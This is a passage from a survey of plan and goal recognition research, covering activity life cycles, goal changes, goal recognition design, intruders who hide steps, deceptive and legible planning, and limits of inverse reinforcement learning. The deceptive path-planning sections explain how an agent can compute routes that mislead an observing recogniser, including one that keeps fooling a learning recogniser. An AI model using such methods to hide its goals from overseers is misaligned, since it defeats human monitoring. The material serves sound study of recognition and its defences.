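| The person achieves it | Achieved | It is complete | Completed |

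The last two states are final, so a person cannot resume an interrupted activity. "Interrupted" has a stronger meaning here than in everyday English.

The rules for walking are as follows, with P for the person, G for the goal and A for any activity:

```
started_at(activity(walking, P, G), T) ←
    holdsAt(goal(G, P) = active, T),
    happensAt(walks(P), T)

suspended_at(activity(walking, P, G), T) ←
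    holdsAt(activity(walking, P, G) = active, T),
    happensAt(stands(P), T)

resumed_at(activity(walking, P, G), T) ←
    holdsAt(activity(walking, P, G) = suspended, T),
    happensAt(walks(P), T)

interrupted_at(activity(A, P, G), T) ←
    happensAt(drop(goal(G, P)), T)

completed_at(activity(A, P, G), T) ←
    happensAt(achieve(goal(G, P)), T)
```

Further rules turn each of these changes into an event that gives the activity its new state, which then persists by inertia. If John tells the app that he is no longer going home, the program ends the activity of walking home because he has dropped that goal, even if he is still walking.

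Kafalı and colleagues illustrate the rules with John's walk home from a bus stop after an evening at the cinema:

| Minute | What happens | What the program infers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | John confirms in the app that he is going home | The goal is active |
| 3 | He walks | Walking is active |
| 14 | His blood glucose is dangerously low, and the app alerts him | A medical emergency |
| 16 | He stands still | Walking is suspended, and standing is active |
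| 19 | He is lying down | Standing is suspended, and John has fallen |
| 20 | The app asks whether he is all right and gets no reply | John has fainted |

The program infers a fall when lying becomes active and standing becomes suspended at the same moment, while walking is already suspended. To infer that John has fainted, it also requires an earlier glucose alert, an unanswered question, and an active goal of getting home. It can then call a doctor and an ambulance, and make the nearest street light flash so they can find him.

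An alternative rule for falls uses only the order of walking, standing and lying. It does not limit how long the person stands, so it would report a fall if John reached home, stood in the kitchen for an hour and went to bed. With the life cycles, arriving home achieves the goal and completes the walk. Walking is therefore not suspended when John lies down, and the program does not infer a fall.

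This works only if the program has a correct record of the goal. In Kafalı and colleagues' system, John adopts, deactivates, reactivates and drops goals in the app, so the program does not infer them from his actions. It works out only whether he has achieved them. It can distinguish a dropped goal from a temporary interruption because he reports the difference. If he decides to stay with a friend and forgets to tell the app, the goal of getting home remains active. If, after a glucose alert, he then ignores a question from the app while lying on the friend's sofa, the program could wrongly infer that he has fainted.

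The example rules also do not fully follow the general design. They suspend the walk whenever John stands still, whether he is waiting at a traffic light or has another goal. The starting rule accepts any active goal, so if John had also entered the goal of buying bread, one walk would start two activities. This is right if the shop is on his way home, but otherwise the program would need information about which goal the walk serves.

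The 2014 prototype gave the expected answers to questions about John's fall, but Kafalı and colleagues did not measure its performance. In *Agent-oriented activity recognition in the event calculus* (2017), they presented a complete implementation and tested it on very large streams of events. These streams came from a program that simulated the daily life of a person with type 1 diabetes, so the tests did not show how well the rules fit real patients.

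A related study used recordings of real people but tested a different method. In *Activity recognition for diabetic patients using a smartphone*, Cvetković, Janko and colleagues asked nine healthy volunteers to carry a phone for two weeks each and label what they were doing. They then used machine learning to identify activities such as eating, exercise, work and sleep from sound, location and movement. The best of five methods was 83.4% accurate.

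In that study, event calculus rules only corrected the machine learning output. If the predictions for three successive minutes were "home", "work" and "home", one rule changed the middle one to "home". This removes many errors, but it would also remove a real interruption, such as a person leaving a meal for a minute to answer the door. Another rule rejected predictions of sleep, work or eating at times when that person did not normally do them. Neither rule used the person's goals, so the 83.4% figure is not evidence that the program can recognise a dropped or suspended goal.

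### Adding and removing intentions

Han and Pereira's incremental recogniser infers intentions from actions and can revise its list of possible intentions as it goes. It uses the same three layers as their earlier network for the fox and the crow, but the designer does not have to build the whole network in advance. The knowledge base contains small fragments, each of which connects one intention to one action or to its causes. For every new action, the recogniser does the following:

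1. It finds the fragments that connect the action to possible intentions and joins them to the current network.
2. It calculates the probability of each intention, given all the actions so far.
3. It removes any intention that is much less probable than the leading one. The intention can return if a later action suggests it.

The recogniser joins fragments with a formula called noisy-OR, which treats each intention as a separate possible cause of the action. Suppose wanting a book would make a man look around with a probability of 0.9, and wanting a drink would do so with a probability of 0.7. If he wants both, the probability that he looks around is 1 − 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.97.

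Han and Pereira return to the elderly man looking for something in his living room, with the light on and the television off. He then opens the fridge, and the probabilities change as follows:

| Latest action | Book | Drink | Remote control | Light switch | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks around | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.01 | Not yet included |
| Opens the fridge | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.47 | Removed | 0.63 |

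Food is now the most probable intention, but a book is not much less probable because the man's earlier searching still counts as evidence for it. He may have given up looking for the book, or he may want something to eat while he reads. The probabilities do not distinguish these cases. The recogniser removes an intention, as it did with the light switch, because it finds the intention improbable, so a removal does not show that the man once had the intention and gave it up.

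The recogniser can also update the probabilities of the causes when circumstances change, since these changes can provide the missing evidence. If the man ate half an hour ago but has drunk nothing for several hours, the probability that he wants a drink rises to 0.77 and the probability that he wants food falls to 0.21.

Han and Pereira first tested the recogniser on commands that 56 people had typed to complete tasks in Linux. The data covered 19 possible goals and 457 successful sessions, with an average of about six commands each. The recogniser made a prediction only when it was confident enough. Its first choice was correct in 78.6% of its predictions, but it made a correct prediction at only 30.8% of all opportunities. When it could name three goals, these figures rose to 87.0% and 51.8%. Han and Pereira chose the confidence thresholds that gave the best results on the same data, so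 the figures may be slightly too high for new users. Each person had only one goal per session, so this test did not cover changes of intention.

For that purpose, they used the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. The "intentions" were seven strategies, such as always cooperating or copying the other player's previous move. Each simulated player followed one strategy for ten rounds, then compared its score with another player's and might adopt that player's strategy for the next ten rounds. In 5% of moves, players did the opposite of what their strategy required.

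The recogniser had to identify both strategies. Without information that the strategy could change, it did worse on the second one because it still used the first ten moves as evidence. Precision improved by about 5% when the recogniser's information included the player's meeting with someone to imitate and the difference in their scores, and by about 15% when it also included the other player's strategy.

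The test shows that context helps, but the third condition provides a very strong clue, since a player that changed strategy could adopt only the one it had just met. The recogniser could also learn from its training data how often players made errors, and players could change strategy only after round ten. In everyday life, people may change their minds at any time and for reasons the recogniser cannot see. The test included no players that followed two strategies at once or returned to an earlier one.

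### Goals that change without warning

More recent methods try to infer from behaviour alone when an agent's goal changed. Online dynamic goal recognition is a different task, in which the recogniser receives new sets of candidate goals over time, whether or not the agent's own goal changes. *Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments* (2025) provides software for testing methods for this task.

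One approach is to allow a small probability of a new goal at every step. Yin, Lu and Mou (2025), in *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics*, use it to predict where a moving person or robot will go. Before each new observation, their program redistributes the probabilities:

```
P(goal i now)  =  the sum over all goals j of
                  P(goal j before) × P(a change from j to i)
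```

The recogniser then updates the result with Bayes' rule. Suppose a pedestrian has two possible destinations, A and B. The recogniser is 99.9% sure of A, and each new movement is four times as likely if the destination is B. If the recogniser assumes that the goal is fixed, B becomes more likely than A only after five such movements. If it allows a 5% chance of a change at each step, this takes two movements. The difference grows with the recogniser's initial confidence. At 99.9999%, the fixed-goal version needs ten movements, while the other still needs two.

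The disadvantage is that a few misleading movements can also have a large effect. Yin and colleagues reduce this problem by estimating how directly the agent moves. A turn away from A is weak evidence for B if the agent has been wandering, but much stronger evidence if it has been walking straight.

In 500 simulated trials, their method outperformed versions that assumed a fixed goal, a fixed level of directness or both. It can run about 547 times per second. However, it represents only one goal at a time. If a pedestrian steps into a shop on the way to the station, the program can model this as a change of goal and then a change back, but not as an interruption during which the pedestrian still intends to catch the train.

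The formula also makes the chance of a change depend only on the current goal, not on how long the agent has pursued it. A mouse that has just found water is likely to keep drinking, but after some time it will probably stop. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) uses a neural network that summarises the agent's whole history, so it can learn changes caused by thirst, tiredness or frustration. The network learns from recordings of behaviour, and the number of possible intentions is fixed. In a test on a simulated grid, it learned such a pattern when a hidden counter determined when the agent changed its goal.

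Cooking is a harder test for plan recognition because many recipes share steps. In *I've Changed My Mind*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) built a system for a robot that takes turns with a person in a kitchen. The robot has a library of 30 recipes and keeps several possible subsets of the person's past actions. If no subset fits any recipe after the person's latest action, the robot infers that the person has changed their mind.

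The robot then looks for past actions that are still useful. It starts with the full list and discards actions, beginning with those that appear in the fewest recipes, until the remaining actions and the latest one fit a single recipe. In a demonstration with a real robot, one of the researchers began to make a berry smoothie and then put yogurt into a glass instead of the blender. The robot recognised the change and began to help with a fruit parfait, for which the berries and yogurt were still useful. The robot also chooses its own actions so that the person's next step will be more informative about the intended recipe. If the robot does the work that many recipes share, the person is left with steps that belong to only a few.

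Ghose and colleagues simulated a person changing from one recipe to another, running all 870 ordered pairs of recipes three times each. Their robot identified the new recipe sooner than an earlier method that relied mainly on the person's latest action. It also did so when the simulated person had a 10% chance of making a mistake at each step.

That result does not show that the robot can tell a mistake from a change of mind. In both cases, when an action fits no recipe still under consideration, the robot looks for a new recipe that includes it. The researchers measured how soon and how often the robot guessed the right recipe, and how many extra steps the pair needed, but not how often the robot wrongly detected a change. The simulated person also changed recipes only once, and never cooked two dishes together or returned to the first recipe. A change can also go unnoticed for some time,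 because the person's actions may still fit the old recipe.

When a person operates a robot by remote control, the recogniser may have only a fraction of a second to notice a change of target. In *GUIDER 2.0*, Contreras, Chiou and colleagues (2026) explain that a recogniser can get stuck on the operator's first target if it reacts too slowly, or make the robot's assistance alternate between two targets if it reacts too quickly. Their system uses a neural network to look for changes in the last three seconds of movement. When it finds one and the recent movement supports another target, the system gives less weight to the old target.

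The network was trained on 175,000 simulated movements. A language model chose each new target from a list and gave a reason for the choice, so that the changes of target would resemble those of a person with a task to complete. On test data, the network detected 96.9% of changes in where the operator was driving the robot and 99.11% of changes in what its arm was reaching for, each within half a second.

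The effect on the final prediction was smaller, because the previous version was already very accurate. In 100 simulated trials, the new system ranked the right object first all 100 times when the robot touched it, and the old one did so 99 times. The main benefit was speed. In 20 recordings of a real robot, the new system settled on the right target earlier in 65% of cases, and the average gain over all 20 was 1.73 seconds. A detected change does not always mean a new goal, because the system also counts a new way of grasping the same object as a change.

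The detection rates also do not measure how often such a system would report a change when there was none. *Human Motion Intent Inferencing in Teleoperation Through a SINDy Paradigm* (2025) describes a program that looked for sudden jumps in the movements of people operating a robot remotely, on the hypothesis that these marked changes of intention. It found an average of 16.6 jumps per recording when the task had two goals, but also 10.5 when there was only one goal and the operator had no other goal to switch to.

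## Agents whose goals are hidden

A recogniser can fail to identify an agent's goal even when it observes every action and the agent never changes its mind. The actions may fit two goals equally well, or the goal may be missing from the recogniser's list. The agent may also be trying to mislead the recogniser, or choose its actions in a way the recogniser does not expect.

### Goals that share a path

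Plans for different goals can begin with the same steps, and an observer who sees only the actions cannot tell which goal the agent has until the plans diverge. In *Goal Recognition Design*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) measure how long this can last by "worst case distinctiveness" (wcd), the largest number of steps an agent can take while still on an optimal path to more than one goal.

Their example is an airport hall with one entrance (S), a gate for domestic flights (D) and a gate for international flights (I). It could look like this:

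```
D  .  .  .  I
.  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .
.  .  S  .  .
```

Passengers move one square at a time, horizontally or vertically, so each gate is six steps away. A passenger who turns left is no longer on a shortest path to I, but one who walks straight ahead for four steps could still be going to either gate, so the wcd is 4.

Adding a single barrier in front of the entrance forces passengers to turn left or right at once, which reduces the wcd to 0. Both gates are still six steps away, so nobody has to walk further.

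To calculate the wcd, Keren and colleagues use a planner to plan jointly for two imaginary passengers, one for each gate. Each step the two take together counts for slightly less. The total reduction is always less than one full step, so a detour never lowers the plan's total. The plan with the lowest total therefore keeps the passengers together for as long as their shortest paths allow, and the number of shared steps is the wcd. If there are more than two goals, the program does this for every pair and takes the largest result.

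A second program looks for actions to remove, on the condition that the shortest path to each goal stays the same length. It considers only actions on the paths that produced the current wcd, because removing any other action would leave those paths in place. Keren and colleagues gave it 30 minutes per problem:

| Type of problem | Searches finished | Problems with a lower wcd | Average reduction in steps |
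|---|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation | 95% | 21% | 3.45 |
| A second grid domain | 85% | 47% | 3.36 |
| Package delivery | 86% | 14% | 3.46 |
| Stacking blocks into words | 63% | 9% | 1 |

When redesign worked on the grids, it often saved several steps, but in most problems the program found no improvement. Removing actions also requires control over the environment, such as an airport's ability to put up barriers. A recogniser watching a cook usually cannot change the recipe.

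The wcd also depends on how well agents plan. In *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2019), passengers may take up to two unnecessary steps, which raises the wcd in the airport hall to 6. A passenger can walk to the far wall, step left and back, and still reach either gate in eight steps. The single barrier no longer helps, so Keren and colleagues use three. Missing sensors cause a similar problem. If the recogniser cannot see some squares, it may miss a passenger's step in the revealing direction. An extra sensor beside the entrance can solve this.

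*Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents* (2024) models how agents actually behave instead of assuming that they behave optimally. It trains a machine learning model to predict the worst-case distinctiveness (wcd) of an environment, then uses the predictions to improve the layout. In experiments with people, the new layouts made participants' goals easier to recognise. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) also considers the opposite aim, a layout that helps agents keep their goals private.

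The recogniser can sometimes change its own situation to get better evidence. In Pereira and Han's fable, for example, the crow could hide its cheese before singing to test the fox. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) is therefore a little too sweeping when it criticises all earlier work for assuming that the recogniser cannot do this.

### Goals missing from the list

Keren and colleagues prove that once a recogniser has seen more steps than the wcd, at most one listed goal fits the behaviour of an optimal agent. "At most one" includes none. Suppose a passenger in the airport hall turns left to visit a pharmacy that is not on the list. A recogniser with Kautz's exhaustiveness assumption would reason as follows:

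```
The passenger is going to D or to I.
The passenger is not going to I.
Therefore the passenger is going to D.
```

The reasoning is valid, but the first premise is false. If the passenger then turns round before reaching the gate, neither goal fits, and a recogniser that accepts only optimal paths will report failure. Reporting failure is better than giving a wrong answer, but the recogniser would also report failure for a passenger who was going to D and took one unnecessary step.

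Probabilities avoid the failure but can hide the fact that no candidate goal explains the behaviour well. Suppose the passenger's movements have a probability of 0.002 if the goal is D and 0.00002 if it is I, and the two goals are equally likely beforehand. After normalisation, D has a probability of 0.99. This means only that the movements are 100 times as likely under goal D as under goal I, and both goals may explain them poorly.

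The recogniser could notice this by checking the total before it normalises. If the observed movements are far less probable than those of ordinary passengers over the same number of steps, the goal may not be on the list. It could also include "some other goal" as a candidate. Suppose this has a prior probability of 0.1, and D and I have 0.45 each. The result then depends heavily on how probable the movements would be under an unknown goal:

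| Probability of the movements under another goal | D | I | Some other goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.002 | 0.85 |
| 0.0005 | 0.94 | 0.009 | 0.05 |

The designer has to estimate this number without knowing what the other goals are. Geib and colleagues' remedy is to let every action count as a goal, but this would not identify the passenger's real purpose. Sadri's WIREC could sometimes identify it by building its own partial plans, but it can propose only goals that can be described with its fluents and actions.

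The usual definition of the task, also used in *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, excludes this problem by assuming that the true goal is in the list. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) proves that one of its landmark methods never scores another goal above the correct one when observations are complete and accurate, but the proof also requires the correct goal to be a candidate. Tests and guarantees based on this assumption therefore reveal little about how a recogniser would treat the visitor to the pharmacy.

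### Intruders who conceal their steps

A computer intruder may have a goal on the list but hide some of the actions that would reveal it. Geib and Goldman handle this by adding possible hidden actions to the observed sequence. In their simplified plan library, an intruder may want to steal data, deface a web page or simply gather information. The first two plans are:

| Goal | Steps |
|---|---|
| Theft | Scan the system, break in, gain full control, copy the data |
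| Vandalism | Scan the system, break in, change a web page |

Both also include erasing the traces, which deletes the event logs. Gathering information requires a scan as well.

Suppose the recogniser sees a break-in and then finds that the logs are gone. The intruder must have scanned the system before the break-in and erased the traces before the logs disappeared, so there are at least two hidden actions. If the recogniser allows for up to three, nine sequences fit:

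| Third hidden action | Number of sequences | Goals that fit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Theft or vandalism |
| Another scan | 4 | Two goals at once |
| Gaining full control | 2 | Theft |
| Changing a web page | 2 | Vandalism |

Geib and Goldman's program infers two actions that it did not observe, but it still rates theft and vandalism as equally likely, so the intruder's goal remains hidden. Observing the intruder gain full control or change a page would distinguish the two goals. If the program observed both actions, it would infer two separate plans, each with its own scan and break-in, because no single plan in its library includes both.

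A recogniser that allows for only two hidden actions and has seen only the break-in will conclude that the intruder cannot have copied any data yet, because copying is the fourth step. But an intruder who hides more actions than the designer expected could already have finished. Geib and Goldman suggest giving each number of hidden actions a probability instead of setting a fixed limit. They also note that some actions are harder to hide than others. A scan may go unnoticed, but an attack that makes the whole system unavailable probably will not.

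In *Plan recognition in intrusion detection systems using logic programming*, Chintabathina, Villacis and colleagues (2012) also used logic for this task, aiming to warn a network administrator before an attack succeeds. In *SoK*, Heinzl and Nissl (2026) reviewed programs that detect intrusions from a computer's own records. They found little use of logic-based methods. Apart from some query systems for event patterns, they found no temporal rule language or stream reasoner from knowledge representation used on these records.

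Their review also shows that forged evidence, which Geib and Goldman left for future work, is still a problem. Of the 38 papers on detectors that they checked, 28 either assumed the records were trustworthy or excluded tampering from their scope. None specified which conclusions would still hold if an attacker deleted, delayed or forged records. For example, an intruder could exploit inertia by deleting the record of a logout so that the user still seems to be logged in.

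### Deceptive routes

An agent can also mislead a recogniser that sees every step. Masters and Sardina, in *Deceptive Path-Planning* (2017), consider a convoy taking an important person to one of several destinations. An observer wants to send an assassin to the right one before the convoy arrives. The convoy can "show the false" by seeming to go somewhere else, or "hide the real" by keeping several destinations equally plausible.

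A step is truthful if the real destination is more probable than every other destination at that point, and deceptive otherwise. The last deceptive point is the last place on the route where the recogniser does not favour the real destination. A deceptive planner tries to put this point as close to the real destination as possible.

The recogniser in their study compares plan costs, as Ramírez and Geffner's does, but uses a simpler formula:

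```
cost difference  =  cost(current location to goal) − cost(start to goal)
```

The goal with the lowest cost difference is the most probable. The formula uses only the start and the current location, so the route between them does not affect the result. The convoy can therefore work out in advance what the recogniser will believe at every point on the map.

It can also calculate how close it can get before the recogniser favours the real destination. Let a be the cost from the start to the real destination, b the cost from the start to a decoy, and c the cost between the two. On the path between the destinations, let x be the distance from the real one at which both are equally probable. Their cost differences are equal there:

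```
x − a  =  (c − x) − b

x      =  (a − b + c) / 2
```

In the airport hall, both gates are six steps from the entrance and four steps from each other, so x is 2. However long a passenger wanders, the recogniser will favour the real gate once the passenger is less than two steps from it. With several decoys, the one that gives the smallest x sets the limit. A decoy directly beyond the real destination is ideal, because b then equals a + c and x is 0. Until the passenger stops, they seem just as likely to continue to the decoy.

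Masters and Sardina tested four kinds of deceptive route on 50 problems based on maps from computer games. They added three decoys to each problem. The last two columns show the share of routes that were deceptive at two points on the way to the limit:

| Route | Average cost | Deceptive at 50% | Deceptive at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path to the real destination | 215.9 | 40% | 12% |
| First to the decoy, then to the real destination | 375.2 | 100% | 100% |
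| Through the point where both are equally probable | 245.2 | 76% | 74% |
| The same, but favouring the decoy on the way | 245.6 | 72% | 70% |
| Only through deceptive locations until the limit | 248.7 | 100% | 100% |

The last route keeps the recogniser from favouring the real destination for as long as possible and is only 15% longer than the shortest path. It took thousands of times longer to compute, but Masters and Sardina point out that preparing a map of probabilities in advance would remove most of this delay.

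The perfect scores are partly a result of the design, because the planner had the recogniser's exact formula and the recogniser made no allowance for deception. If a convoy drives up to the decoy and continues without stopping, a person will realise that the decoy was not its destination, but a recogniser that ignores the route will not detect this. *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning*, by Price, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, later extended deception from routes to other planning problems, using landmarks among other methods.

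### Deceiving a recogniser that learns

A trick that works once may fail when the agent repeats it. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, tested this on grids of 49 by 49 and 100 by 100 squares, with obstacles and five possible destinations. Each run consisted of 400 journeys, and they repeated the experiment 100 times. Each journey had four stages:

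1. The agent travels to its destination.
2. The recogniser, a neural network that they had trained on ordinary shortest paths, sees the first 40% to 60% of the route and gives each destination a probability.
3. The recogniser finds out the full route and the real destination, and learns from them.
4. The agent finds out what probabilities the recogniser gave, and adjusts its own behaviour.

The agent receives a reward for arriving, with a larger bonus if the recogniser gave the real destination a low probability, and loses points for each move. A simple learning agent always lags behind, because it adapts to the recogniser's last prediction while the recogniser is already learning from the same journey. Cao and colleagues' agent, DeMP, therefore also adjusts the starting point for its later learning after every two journeys, so that it can adapt more quickly to a recogniser that keeps changing.

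An older deceptive method with mostly fixed routes worked well at first, but the recogniser soon learned to identify the real destination. The simple learning agent also became easier to predict. DeMP continually varied its routes, which kept the probability of the real destination lowest throughout the 400 journeys but made the routes slightly longer.

In another test, pirates chased the agent by heading for whichever destination the recogniser ranked most likely. Cao and colleagues ran 100 trials with agents and recognisers that had already completed 50, 200 or 400 journeys. The pirates caught every kind of agent more often as the recogniser gained experience, though the capture rate rose most slowly for DeMP, the best method.

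Two features of the experiment favour the agent. The agent sees the recogniser's predictions after every journey, which a real opponent would probably keep secret. The recogniser makes only one small adjustment per journey, based on the latest route alone, and might do better if it retrained on all earlier routes. The reason DeMP works is also uncertain. The mathematical argument that DeMP anticipates the recogniser's learning relies on second-order terms, but the program omits terms of this kind to save computation.

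### Plans that are easy to read

A cooperative agent can use the same kind of model to make its goal obvious. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, call such plans legible. Their program generates up to 200 different plans for the real goal and simulates how a recogniser would respond to each step. It scores each plan by how close the recogniser's probabilities are, on average, to certainty about the real goal. It can also subtract a penalty for length.

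The plan has to be legible to the person watching, who may know less than the agent. In one example, a robot searches a building for survivors while a commander follows it on a map that doesn't show obstacles. The robot can see the obstacles, but it has to judge how its route will look on the commander's map. A detour around rubble might make the commander think the robot is going to another room.

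Persiani and Hellström tested the method on nine kinds of planning problem, with ten problems of each kind and four candidate goals per problem. With 200 plans to choose from, the average results relative to the optimal plan were:

| Penalty for length | Legibility | Length of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.54 times | 2.09 times |
| Small (0.01) | 1.16 times | 1.36 times |
| Large (0.1) | 1.01 times | The same |

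The results behind these averages vary widely between types of problem. When the simulated recogniser saw every detail and there was no penalty, plans for activities on a campus became 1.32 times as legible and only 1.1 times as long. Plans for stacking blocks became 2.44 times as legible but 6.24 times as long, because the program can repeat actions that point to the real goal. In the computer-intrusion problems, no plan was more legible than the optimal one.

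Deception and legibility both usually require a longer plan, so a recogniser cannot determine from a detour alone whether the agent is hiding its goal or revealing it. Persiani and Hellström measured legibility only with a simulated recogniser and left tests with people for later. They cite earlier experiments by Anca Dragan and colleagues in which people worked more smoothly with a robot whose movements were legible.

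### Unknown rationality

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour, without needing a list of candidate goals. The reward function assigns a number to each outcome or action according to how much the agent wants it. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot determine the reward function if the recogniser does not know how rational the agent is.

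Suppose a man always chooses tea when someone offers him tea or coffee. At least three explanations fit:

| What he wants | How he chooses | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| Tea | He takes what he wants most | Chooses tea |
| Coffee | He takes what he wants least | Chooses tea |
| Neither more than the other | He takes tea out of habit | Chooses tea |

The second explanation sounds absurd, but the observations do not rule it out. The general argument has four steps:

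1. An agent's behaviour results from its reward function R and its way of choosing p. Together they determine its policy, which specifies what it would do in every situation.
2. Many different pairs produce the same policy. For example, reversing every preference in R and also making the agent seek the worst outcome instead of the best leaves the policy unchanged.
3. Even a complete record of what the agent would do in every situation reveals only the policy. More observations therefore cannot separate these pairs.
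4. Choosing the simplest pair does not help, because some of the wrong pairs are also simple.

The fourth step relies on measuring a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Suppose a program describes the man's real preferences and his real way of choosing, including his biases. A few extra lines can reverse both. Another few lines can calculate his policy, replace his way of choosing with the rule "follow this policy, whatever the reward", and set every reward to zero. The number of extra lines does not depend on how complicated the man is.

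The wrong pairs are therefore never much more complex than the right one. They may even be simpler, since a full account of human preferences and biases would probably be very long. So preferring simple explanations gives no good reason to choose the right pair.

The difference between the pairs does not matter for prediction. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post that discusses this result, compares them to two theories of physics that always make the same predictions. But the difference matters for a program designed to help the man. If the program assumes that he wants coffee but habitually chooses badly, it will bring him coffee.

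### What further assumptions can settle

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that inferring preferences requires "normative" assumptions, which the observations cannot supply, but they do not conclude that it is impossible. One such assumption is that people usually choose what they want, and another is that they do not enjoy pain.

According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), every inference of this kind has to assume some relation between rewards and behaviour. One common choice is Boltzmann rationality, under which an agent can make mistakes but is more likely to choose better actions. For a single choice between tea and coffee, this gives:

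```
P(tea) / P(coffee)  =  exp(β × (value of tea − value of coffee))
```

If the man chooses tea nine times out of ten, the ratio is 9. The value of tea is then about 2.2 higher than that of coffee if β = 1, and about 2.2 lower if β = −1. The data are the same either way, so the conclusion that he likes tea depends on the assumption that β is positive.

This assumption rules out the reversed preferences but does not remove every ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that different rewards can produce the same behaviour in one environment and different behaviour in another. Suppose a passenger always takes the stairs because the escalator is usually broken. A reward for arriving quickly and a reward for using the stairs both fit this behaviour. They lead to different predictions only after someone repairs the escalator.

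Assuming an agent's goal can help researchers infer its beliefs. For example, if they assume that a player wants to win a game, they can use the player's choice of serves to infer what the player believes each serve will do. But they cannot then use the same choices to test whether the player wants to win.

A more realistic model of the agent is not always enough to identify its goals either. Many people prefer a small reward today to a larger one tomorrow, but would wait the extra day if both rewards were delayed by a year. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, show that the behaviour of such agents generally does not reveal enough about the reward to identify the best policy, even if the recogniser knows how they discount the future.

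The result also applies to recognisers that assume near-optimal action. In the earlier example of Ramírez and Geffner's formula, the observed actions made a plan for goal A cheaper by 2 and a plan for goal B more expensive by 3. The answer depends on the sign of β:

| Assumption | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| The agent prefers cheaper plans (β = 1) | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| The agent prefers more expensive plans (β = −1) | 0.11 | 0.89 |

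Few agents seek out inefficient plans for their own sake, so a positive β is usually reasonable. Mild inefficiency is harder to interpret. A passenger who takes ten steps to a gate six steps away may be careless, hiding the destination, or enjoying the walk. These explanations assume different preferences and different ways of choosing, but all of them fit the ten steps.

A recogniser that only has to predict the gate can test its assumptions, because it eventually sees where passengers go. It can learn from past journeys that people often take detours, even if it never learns why. *GRAIL* (2026) similarly learns a separate policy for each goal from demonstrations, which need not be optimal, and then chooses the goal whose policy best fits the new behaviour. Each demonstration is labelled with its goal, information that the behaviour alone does not contain. The method cannot recognise a goal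 for which it has no demonstrations.
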